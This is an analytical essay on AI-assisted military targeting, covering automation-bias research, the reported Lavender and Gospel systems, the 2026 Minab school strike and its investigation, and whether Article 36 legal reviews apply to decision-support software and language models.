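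But people may accept wrong advice from software even when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers rated only 45.5% of the images correctly, and inexperienced readers only 19.8%. When the suggestions were right, the most experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly. Soldiers who use a mostly accurate program for months may come to trust it similarly, and a short experiment with random advice would not reveal that.

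*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of the military studies, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found no automation bias. Its two experiments found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

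This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the computer recommends, because it combines military participants with realistic software. It does not show that they can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Someone who distrusts all software will reject both alike, and explanations that restore trust will help only if the recommendation is correct. Distrust also requires knowing that software is involved. In the drone case, the strike commander thought an analyst had identified the car, so any aversion to algorithms could not have protected the people inside.

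Fatigue is another difference between an experiment and a war. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a test in which participants looked for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. The cues did not improve detection when people were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Errors can also stem from decisions higher up rather than from an individual's automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that this happens when standard procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An investigator would therefore need to examine those procedures as well as the analyst's screen.

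### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegations of hurried checking concern Israel's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that reportedly marks people as suspected militants. He cited six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, up to about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The six also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

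The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either the error rate or the 20-second figure. Commentary in Common Dreams repeats both as fact. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its information systems were only tools for analysts. It has also defended software that finds targets. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, quotes a senior intelligence official who said such a system allowed precise strikes "causing great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants". GRIP contrasts this claim with the death toll, which Gaza's authorities put at more than 45,000 by mid-December 2024.

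Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If so, an analyst who follows a rule that accepts one wrong target in ten is carrying out a policy, not carelessly skipping a required check. Whoever set that policy then bears more of the responsibility for the harm that the system's mistakes cause.

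Less is known about Gospel. According to Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond*, human analysts must approve its recommendations, but nobody outside the military knows how often they reject one. The rejection rate would help show whether this check works, although a low rate could mean either excellent software or inattentive analysts. Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

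Casualty figures cannot show how many people died because software misidentified someone. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83% of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians, and argues that decision-support systems contributed to the toll. They may well have, but the figure also reflects the choice of bombs, the tactics and the number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept for each target.

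### The case that software reduces harm

Supporters of decision support argue that people also make terrible mistakes, and that software can detect civilians whom a busy officer would overlook. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, a Palantir engineer describes a program that searches data for signs of civilians near a target, including people just passing through. Users confirm or reject each detection, and confirmed detections can be included in the estimate of civilian harm. This is a sensible use of the technology, and its mistakes seem less dangerous because falsely detecting a civilian would more often delay a strike than cause one. However, the claim comes from the company that sells the program, and it includes no figures for how many strikes the program has changed.

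A better-documented example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computers had correctly classed the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement. Everyone on board might have survived if the crew had trusted the computers more. The case shows that algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of software, can lead to civilian deaths too. But a decision about one aircraft in 1988 is weak evidence of how accurate the software that now sorts thousands of cars and buildings is.

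The Pentagon defends the Maven Smart System for its effect on judgement as well as speed. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the system amplifies human judgement and that the war against Iran was validating this approach. The evidence in the testimony included a fourfold increase in users and faster targeting, neither of which measures civilian harm.

Faster processing could give officers more time to examine each target, or it could let them attack more targets. According to Just Security, US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. Armies can prepare targets long before a war, so the number does not show how long anyone spent on each, but it does suggest that the US used much of the added speed to strike more targets. If software halved the share of strikes that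 hit the wrong target but allowed ten times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would still rise fivefold.

Shereshevsky worries about the scale of attacks even when every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or process more targets. In his illustration, a human team might identify 100 targets a year, while software could generate 50 a day. He acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. Nobody yet knows whether an army determined to attack widely would cause much less destruction without the software.

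### Does human approval still amount to control?

The US military usually answers these concerns by saying that people remain in charge. The head of US Central Command has confirmed that it uses AI but says that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the moderator of a panel at CFR, an American foreign policy institute. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that this may not be enough, because people have less time to intervene as software does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets. The witnesses were concerned about more than just weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

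This was probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses included staff of Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Carnegie Endowment. Human Rights Watch had set out a fuller version of the argument in June. The organization holds that the law presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures needed to exercise judgement. It also argues that an army that creates time pressure by choosing faster software cannot use that pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. That seems right when the army could safely have waited, but it is harder to apply when the enemy is about to fire.

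*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) likewise lists speed as only one of the things that can distort oversight, along with system errors and cognitive bias. The drone case shows why the others matter. The car posed no immediate threat, and the strike commander had ten more minutes to watch it. But he had no particular reason to use that time, because nobody had told him that the identification came from software. More time would have helped the people in the car only if someone had used it to question the identification.

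## The Minab school strike and its investigation

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school had once been part of the neighboring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Anonymous officials said an American targeting database still listed the building as military. US forces planned the first day's strikes using the Maven Smart System, and people disagree about how much the software contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but does not appear to have published its findings.

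### The school and the missile

Satellite images show, independently of official statements, roughly when the Shajareh Tayyebeh school became separate from the base. A Washington Post analysis reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 image that shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Anyone who compared a recent image with one from before 2015 could have noticed the change.

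The evidence that the missile was American is also strong. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments that Bellingcat and others identified as parts of a Tomahawk. According to ProPublica, the United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles. But President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". Days later, an unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). By June, the US had said on the record only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war.

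Airwars counts at least two missiles on the school and an adjacent pharmacy, while Just Security reported three on the compound in quick succession. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). If so, the mistake lay in what planners believed about the building, not in a missile straying from the base next door.

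The mission accused the US of recklessness and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. It did not find that planners knew the building was a school. The accusation of recklessness does not settle whether the strike was a crime. The US had not answered the mission's requests for information in June, and the State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

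### The death toll

The Minab prosecutor gave the most detailed count, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, 156 in all. The pupils were 73 boys and 47 girls, so the common description of Shajareh Tayyebeh as a girls' school is at best incomplete. Other counts are higher.

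| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by AP | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| US senators, citing press reports | At least 175 | About 120 |

Some news organisations quote Iranian state media as reporting 168 people killed, while others give 168 children and 14 adults. The second figure probably comes from mistaking the total for the number of children. The UN mission attributes at least 178 deaths to the strikes on Minab and, the same day, the city of Lamerd. It counted 22 dead in Lamerd, which leaves about 156 for Minab. That matches the prosecutor's figure, though the mission may have relied on the prosecutor's list. Airwars records at least 95 people wounded.

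### How the school stayed on the target list

The site in Minab was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance rather than find during the fighting. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders explain that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Planners would have removed the site if anyone had identified it on the list as a school.

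The Defense Intelligence Agency helps develop those targets. Its coding still labelled the school building as military when the information reached Central Command, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. The New York Times reported their account, which also appears in The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst reportedly wrote that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. These details come from press reports cited in a letter from 25 Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The Decoder attributes the account of the missed note to the Los Angeles Times.

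Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources said that ignoring the alerts contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, people chose to bypass the final safeguard, and an investigator would need to know who made that choice and under what instructions.

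Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti's experts say that a reviewer who saw something odd would have asked for computer-vision software to compare images from different dates. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this. The procedure has a weakness, because the software best at finding subtle changes runs only after a person becomes suspicious.

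Nearly everything reported about the database, the note and the warnings comes from anonymous officials, and the senators added "if accurate". Several outlets published similar accounts, but they may have spoken to the same people, so the number of articles is weak confirmation. The satellite images make the central claim more credible because they show that the building had looked like a school for about eight years before a missile hit it. An old database entry is the simplest explanation.

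The failure resembles the surveillance drone case, in which the purchasing office left the software's worst error rate out of the manual. In both cases, someone had information that might have saved lives, but it did not reach the people deciding on the strike. The drone's software made the original mistake, however, whereas people appear to have created and kept the wrong entry for Minab.

### What the Maven Smart System does

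The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data. Officers can use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. It can suggest targets, rank them, and help choose the munitions and calculate the fuel. The system also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

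*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help select weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether the school was one of them. Suggesting a target could mean finding a site that nobody had considered, or moving an entry up a list that analysts had compiled years earlier. If the software moved the Minab site up such a list, it would have started from the wrong label.

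### The dispute over Maven's part

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blame humans. They told him in March that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. Reuters had found the school by scanning Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than analysts.

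That argument is persuasive about where the error started but less so about what AI would have done. Maven was already in use, and no public account suggests that it identified the school. A program that can check business listings protects civilians only if someone designs it to make that check and planners act on the result.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review were giving Bloomberg a less favourable account of the software. According to Erfan, they listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline overstates these findings by saying the Pentagon "blames" AI.

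If this account is accurate, the staff erred more by treating the absence of a warning as reassurance than by accepting a wrong recommendation. The experiment with West Point cadets could not detect this form of automation bias. Someone should have told users during training whether Maven checked the age of its sources. If nobody did, the officials who introduced Maven bear some responsibility for the misunderstanding.

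Palantir told Bloomberg that it does not answer for the data in Maven and that spotting flaws in the intelligence is not its job. It added that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible and that somebody could have asked for it before the war. It does not prove that the earlier version was defective, because companies often improve products after accidents they did not cause.

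The reports by CNN and Bloomberg are hard to reconcile, because CNN's sources describe alerts that people ignored, while Bloomberg's describe a program that failed to raise an alert. Both could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if some staff saw warnings that others did not. The distinction matters for assigning responsibility, because an officer who dismissed a warning made a decision that an investigator can question, while one who never received a warning may have had no reason for doubt.

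Accounts also differ on how rushed the planning was. Erfan's summary says that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time than in past conflicts to finalise the first day's 1,000 or more targets. The senators' letter says that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Both can be right if the target list was finalised late in the planning.

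A deadline would not necessarily have made checking impossible. Nobody has published how long it takes to re-verify a target, but if each one took an analyst an hour, 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in two and a half days. The US chose the day the war began, so it could presumably have taken that time or started with fewer targets.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears in the headlines. No public evidence shows that Maven created the false label, and Albergotti's sources do not deny that fast software can outpace human review. Most plausibly, people made the error, and software and haste helped it go uncorrected until the strike. But a slower process might not have saved the school, because staff reportedly reviewed the site several times in peacetime and left the database unchanged.

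### How the US military investigates civilian harm

An American investigation usually starts with an initial assessment, in which officials check whether civilians were harmed and whether US forces may have been operating in the area. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, explained in The Jerusalem Post that a formal investigation typically follows if the answer to both is yes.

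In the formal stage, investigators examine records and interview witnesses. Officials expected this stage of the Minab investigation to take months and to include everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. A command investigation is administrative, so it can recommend discipline or new procedures, but a conviction would require prosecutors to bring a separate case.

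Senior officers then review the findings and decide which to accept. The military may publish a version with secret material removed, or brief Congress privately. The institution under investigation therefore controls much of what the public learns. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation into the Minab strike, which his own command had carried out.

An independent investigation reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to the need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is a reasonable explanation for an inquiry into a database entry nearly a decade out of date. But CNN also reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, according to Crust News. That review would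 have been an obvious place to start if the Pentagon wanted to understand years of intelligence failures. One official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and kept others from looking into it.

Rachel VanLandingham, a former senior legal adviser at Central Command, told the BBC that the government's response "strikingly departs from the standard response". She said earlier administrations had at least shown a commitment to the law of war. By comparison, the military at first defended the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, including seven children, but publicly admitted its mistake within three weeks.

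### The civilian harm mitigation programme

The Kabul strike was one reason Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, approved a plan in August 2022 to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan assigned specialists to the military's regional commands, where they were to help planners understand where civilians lived and worked, and to make sure that someone assessed reports of deaths. The plan also set up a centre to train staff and collect lessons from past operations. It covered harm from military operations generally, so it applied whether or not any software involved counted as a weapon.

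Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since dismantled most of it. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon cut the staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

A specialist looking for civilians near the base might well have found the school, which had painted walls and a football pitch. But even the full programme might not have prevented the strike. If ten specialists had divided 1,000 targets, each would have had 100 to check. The wrong database entry also went uncorrected while the programme was still growing. The programme's staff would probably have helped most by correcting entries long before a war, but that work is slow and easy to cut because nobody sees the deaths it prevents.

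The cuts also weakened the response after the strike. Fewer specialists remained to collect evidence from outside the military, such as satellite images and witness accounts, or to insist on correcting the procedures that had failed.

### The unpublished report

In March, within weeks of the strike, six Democratic senators demanded an explanation, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth about the use of AI in Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. In May, Cooper called the investigation "complex" and promised to publish its findings once it was finished.

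By June, some senators were trying to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). When a reporter asked Trump that month whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, which also reported that the findings might be classified. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited a US official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

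The senators' letter of 13 July asked for four things within one week: the complete investigation, an unclassified public version, a plan to prevent similar errors, and a briefing. It also raised the questions of how intelligence databases are connected and whether the Pentagon had enough trained targeting staff. The senators wanted repairs to the targeting system as well as an account of who was at fault, which is sensible because so many people had the chance to correct the error.

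The deadline passed without a public report. In September, the Bloomberg investigation and the UN mission's findings appeared within days of each other. Republican congressman Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentioned the school. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. According to Crust News, the report had by then been almost finished for months. Holding it until after the elections is hard to justify on security grounds, because the elections did not affect which intelligence sources needed protection.

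The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the election, and no disciplinary action has become public more than nine months after the strike on Minab. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, the military published a redacted investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people, though it brought no criminal charges.

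## Whether Article 36 reviews reach systems that are not weapons

An Article 36 review takes place before forces use a new system, whereas an investigation such as the one into the Minab strike begins after people have died. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that only helps people choose targets, though several recent writers think it does. A driverless supply truck falls outside the article on almost any reading.

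### The text

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies whenever a state party studies, develops, buys or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must then determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state.

Article 36 does not define its key terms, name a reviewer or prescribe a method. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby 2006) gives the advice of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on these points. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017) describes in unusual detail what governments told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) they do in practice, though some of the national rules may have changed since.

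### How a review works

A review starts when someone tells the reviewers about a new item. In Belgium, the head of a programme to develop or buy a weapon, means or method of warfare must notify the defence ministry's chief lawyer, who passes the file to a review commission unless the item falls outside those terms. The Dutch process starts with a request from the service that wants the weapon or ammunition. An army can therefore miss a review without anyone deciding to skip it, if a purchasing official does not think of the item as a weapon. In both invented cases, the purchasing office made that judgement alone.

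Norway's rule is better on this point. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the paperwork for any acquisition that needs the ministry's approval must show that someone has assessed the acquisition under international law, unless it obviously falls outside Article 36. Lawand and colleagues sensibly advise officials who are in doubt to ask the review authority, but this helps only if the official has doubts.

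Lawand and colleagues count an item as "new" if a state is acquiring it for the first time or a modification has given it a different function, even if it is not a recent invention. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adds that software developed for the police needs a review once a state decides to use it in war. This could matter a great deal for face recognition and other programs that began as civilian products.

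States choose their own reviewers. Belgium's commission has six permanent members, including lawyers, an adviser on research and technology, and a military doctor. Sweden uses a delegation that is independent of the government, although the government appoints its members. In Britain, serving military lawyers conduct the reviews, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews*. Buchan argues that reviewers need not be engineers but must understand test results well enough to judge them, which may mean consulting the company that built the system. That company usually knows the most about the system's faults, but it also has a financial interest in selling the system.

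The reviewers then collect evidence. Germany asks for a technical description that includes the item's reliability and the risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. Belgium's commission can run its own tests. Dutch reviewers never accept a manufacturer's assurance that its product is lawful. They usually leave reliability out of the review because the purchasing process covers it, but they can consider any reliability data they receive.

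Leaving reliability to the purchasing office makes sense for a rifle, because a rifle that jams mainly endangers the soldier holding it. It works badly for recognition software, because the error rate largely determines how many civilians the software endangers. In the surveillance drone case, a reviewer who did this would have relied on the same people who kept the 11% error rate out of the manual.

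AI also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Buchan points out that software can pass its tests without anyone being able to explain why, so reviewers cannot be sure that it will perform as well in a new place. It may have learned from incomplete or biased data, and some systems keep learning after testing. An enemy can also trick it, for example by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Human Rights Watch adds that the formal methods engineers use to verify other systems are hard to apply to AI, so armies depend on simulations and trials that give only a partial picture. Buchan would have reviewers tightly restrict or refuse a system unless technical experts can satisfy them that it is predictable and secure.

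Reviewers next ask whether a specific legal rule bans or restricts the item, as treaties do for poison and blinding lasers. If not, they apply general rules, such as the bans on causing unnecessary suffering and on weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. They must also consider other law that binds the state. Belgium, for example, checks weapons against the right to life, and Buchan thinks a mass surveillance system would raise questions about privacy.

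Reviewers consider only an item's normal or expected use, since a soldier can misuse almost anything. They cannot determine in advance whether a particular attack will be proportionate, because that depends on the target and who is nearby. They can only ask whether the item makes the rules harder to follow. A program that labels vehicles will nearly always have some lawful use, so reviewers are unlikely to prohibit it outright.

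Reviews usually end in approval with conditions. Dutch reviewers may approve, approve with conditions or reject, and by 2017 they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition unconditionally. Once the Dutch defence minister signs the decision, it binds the armed forces. The Belgian and Norwegian committees only give advice, though commanders and ministers usually follow it. Sweden's delegation cannot block a weapon either, but it can urge the agency concerned to redesign the weapon or limit its use.

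Conditions on how an AI system may be used are probably the most useful result of a review. Lawand and colleagues recommend writing them into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where soldiers will see them. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they used the vehicle only in those favorable conditions.

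With the company's test report, a reviewer in the drone case could similarly have required the display to show confidence scores and forbidden analysts to rely on the label for any car with a load on its roof. The reviewer could also have required a second source whenever a strike could wait, which is stricter than the intelligence commander's "when time allows". Any of these conditions might have saved the three people in the car.

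### Three readings of "weapon, means or method"

Reviewers reach these questions only if the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare. The narrow reading of these terms covers things that themselves do harm and the ways forces use them. The functional reading adds anything integral to an attack, and the broad reading adds anything that shapes how force is used. Few states or writers fit neatly into one of these readings.

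The clearest narrow definition comes from a 1979 US Army regulation, quoted by Buchan, which limits a "weapons system" to the weapon and those components that directly injure people or damage property. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but some states it does bind take a similar view. Belgium defines a weapon as something designed to put people or equipment out of action, and treats a "means" as falling within that definition. The Netherlands avoids strict definitions, but its commission reviews instruments intended to cause harm or damage.

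Even these states may review some software. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland accepted that lawyers reviewing a missile need to consider a targeting sensor installed as a critical part of the missile system. Buchan applies the same logic to Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system that identifies incoming rockets, predicts where they will land and fires at them. Buchan counts the whole system as a weapon because nothing interrupts the chain from identification to interception. The surveillance drone is different because an analyst, a commander and an aircrew stand between the software and the missile.

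A reasonable argument for the narrow reading is that the Protocol's general limits on weapons mostly concern physical effects, and a planning program cannot by itself cause unnecessary suffering. But the word "means" would add little if it covered only weapons. According to Klonowska, the drafters deliberately left the scope open, partly so that states could not avoid review by inventing a new kind of tool. That favours a wider reading, though how wide remains unclear.

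Buchan holds the functional reading. It builds on Justin McClelland's definition of means as equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability, and on a 2017 SIPRI report, which concluded that a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel are means of warfare by that test, as is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli program that tracks suspects to their homes. In Buchan's view, this holds even though humans make the final decision, because the programs help them find people and buildings to attack. Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate.

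The exclusion of maps is questionable. Planners use maps to see what stands next to a target, so a mapping program that omitted a school could mislead them as badly as a wrong label would. Buchan's own test seems to include the program if planners used it for that purpose.

Klonowska calls for a review of all "technologies of warfare", but narrows that category with four criteria. Reviewers would ask whether the item could lead to a breach of the law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it interprets or filters information instead of merely displaying it, and whether the army intends to use it in hostilities. Software that marks targets in a video would meet the third criterion, but a camera that only sends the video would not. Her position is therefore close to Buchan's.

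Australia also tends to interpret the scope of review broadly. Lawand and colleagues quote a 2005 instruction that counted "targeting devices" as weapons. A more recent Australian Department of Defence rule requires legal review of new or materially modified weapons, means and methods of warfare before they enter service.

The ICRC has moved towards the broad reading. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it argued in 2025 that states should review decision-support systems as means of warfare when they are built into weapon platforms, and as methods of warfare when they influence how forces use weapons. The second group could include a program that recommends when to attack or which bomb to use, even if it never identifies a target.

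Norway and Germany had already adopted broad wording. Norway requires systems that support operational planning to be assessed under international law, the clearest official commitment to reviewing decision-support software in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey. Germany defines a means of warfare as an object that is not a weapon but directly influences "offensive or defensive capabilities". It may also review systems with both civilian and military uses if their intended use clearly contributes to warfare.

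Both sides can cite the ICRC's 2006 guide, which describes the scope of review as "weapons in the widest sense" and the ways forces use them. Its list of what to review is almost entirely weapons, but it also covers the tactics and operating procedures for using them, which an AI program could plausibly change.

Other national positions are less clear. Sweden reviews new military means and methods as well as weapons, but it is unclear from that wording alone whether planning software counts. McClelland's article gives one British officer's view, which does not commit the British government. Blanchard and Bruun concluded in 2025 that states and experts had yet to address the question systematically.

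| Reading | The supply truck | The surveillance drone |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: things that do harm themselves | No review. The truck is unarmed, and the army does not intend it to hurt anyone. | No review. The drone carries no weapon, and a separate aircraft fires. |
| Functional: anything integral to an attack | No review. Carrying water to a depot is not part of an attack. | Review of the recognition software, because the army uses its labels to choose targets. Plain video would not need one. |
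| Broad: anything that shapes how force is used | Probably no review. Supplies keep an army fighting but do not shape how it uses force. | Review of the software, and probably of the procedure for passing its labels to a strike commander. |

Germany's definition is the most likely to include the truck, since soldiers cannot fight for long without water. But the same could be true of boots and tents, and the word "directly" seems intended to exclude such things. The case for including the truck would be stronger if it were carrying shells to guns during a battle, yet it would be no more likely to hit a pedestrian. Article 36 fits this problem poorly because its scope depends on what a system contributes to the fighting, not on how dangerous it is to bystanders.

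A review might not have protected the family on the road. The rules that reviewers know best concern attacks, and this was an accident. The right to life would give them a more useful basis for assessing the truck, at least in a country like Belgium. Reviewers would probably have restricted the truck to closed routes, but the purchasing office had already done that, and the battalion commander ignored the restriction.

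For the drone, the choice of reading determines whether a review takes place at all. The functional reading seems the most persuasive, because under it the word "means" adds something to Article 36 and the review stays focused on the decisions that the laws of war govern. It also avoids an arbitrary result of the narrow reading, under which recognition software needs a review when a company installs it in a missile but not when it runs on an analyst's computer.

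### Could anyone review a database or a language model?

International lawyers already accept that code can need a review. Klonowska notes that the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for reviews of cyber means of warfare. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, reports that Canada said in 2022 that the duty applies to some cyber capabilities but not all. But a database is harder to test than a cyber weapon, which reviewers can release on a copy of a network and observe, because the database's effects depend on who reads it and what they do next.

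A database that only stores information would probably fail Klonowska's third test, because it does not interpret anything. It might still count under the functional reading if planners draw targets from it. But reviewers could not check every entry, and the entries change constantly. A 2014 review of the American target database would have found nothing wrong with the entry for Minab, because the building was not yet a separate school.

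Reviewers could instead examine the design, asking whether each entry shows when it was last checked and whether a correction an analyst makes in one program reaches the others. Press reports suggest that failures of this kind helped keep the school on the target list. A reviewer might have barred strikes based on entries nobody had compared with a recent image. But CNN's sources described people ignoring alerts to recheck old intelligence, and those people might have ignored this rule too.

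An old database must also count as "new" to need review under Article 36. Buchan would require another review only after a material change. Adding a thousand targets to a list would not be a material change, but connecting the list to software that ranks the targets might well be, since that changes what the list does.

General-purpose language models are also hard to review, because a review judges an item's normal or expected use. A model that can summarise a report, write code or suggest a target has no single expected use, so a legal opinion on the model alone would be either very vague or very long. Human Rights Watch warns against treating AI as one "weapon" that lawyers can define and regulate in isolation, because armies combine it with data and other software in many layers.

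Reviewing a particular setup is more promising. Reviewers could examine one version of the model, connected to specified sources, for one task, such as summarising intelligence for target files. Testers could give it reports that mention civilians near a target and count how often its summaries omit the civilians. The approval would cover that version and that task, so anyone who wanted the model to propose targets would have to seek approval again.

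People find new uses for software without asking permission. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that such a shift should trigger a new review. An army could block some uses technically, but a language model accepts requests in ordinary words, and nobody can list every way of asking it for a target. Reviewers would probably learn more from logs of users' requests than from the original description of the system's purpose.

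### Who conducts reviews, and who has to

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews. Buchan takes the second figure from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in Australia's The Strategist, so it may be somewhat out of date. Some governments may also conduct reviews without announcing them, but the gap is too wide for secrecy to explain much of it. In 2006, Lawand and colleagues could name only six states that had shared the text of their procedures with the ICRC.

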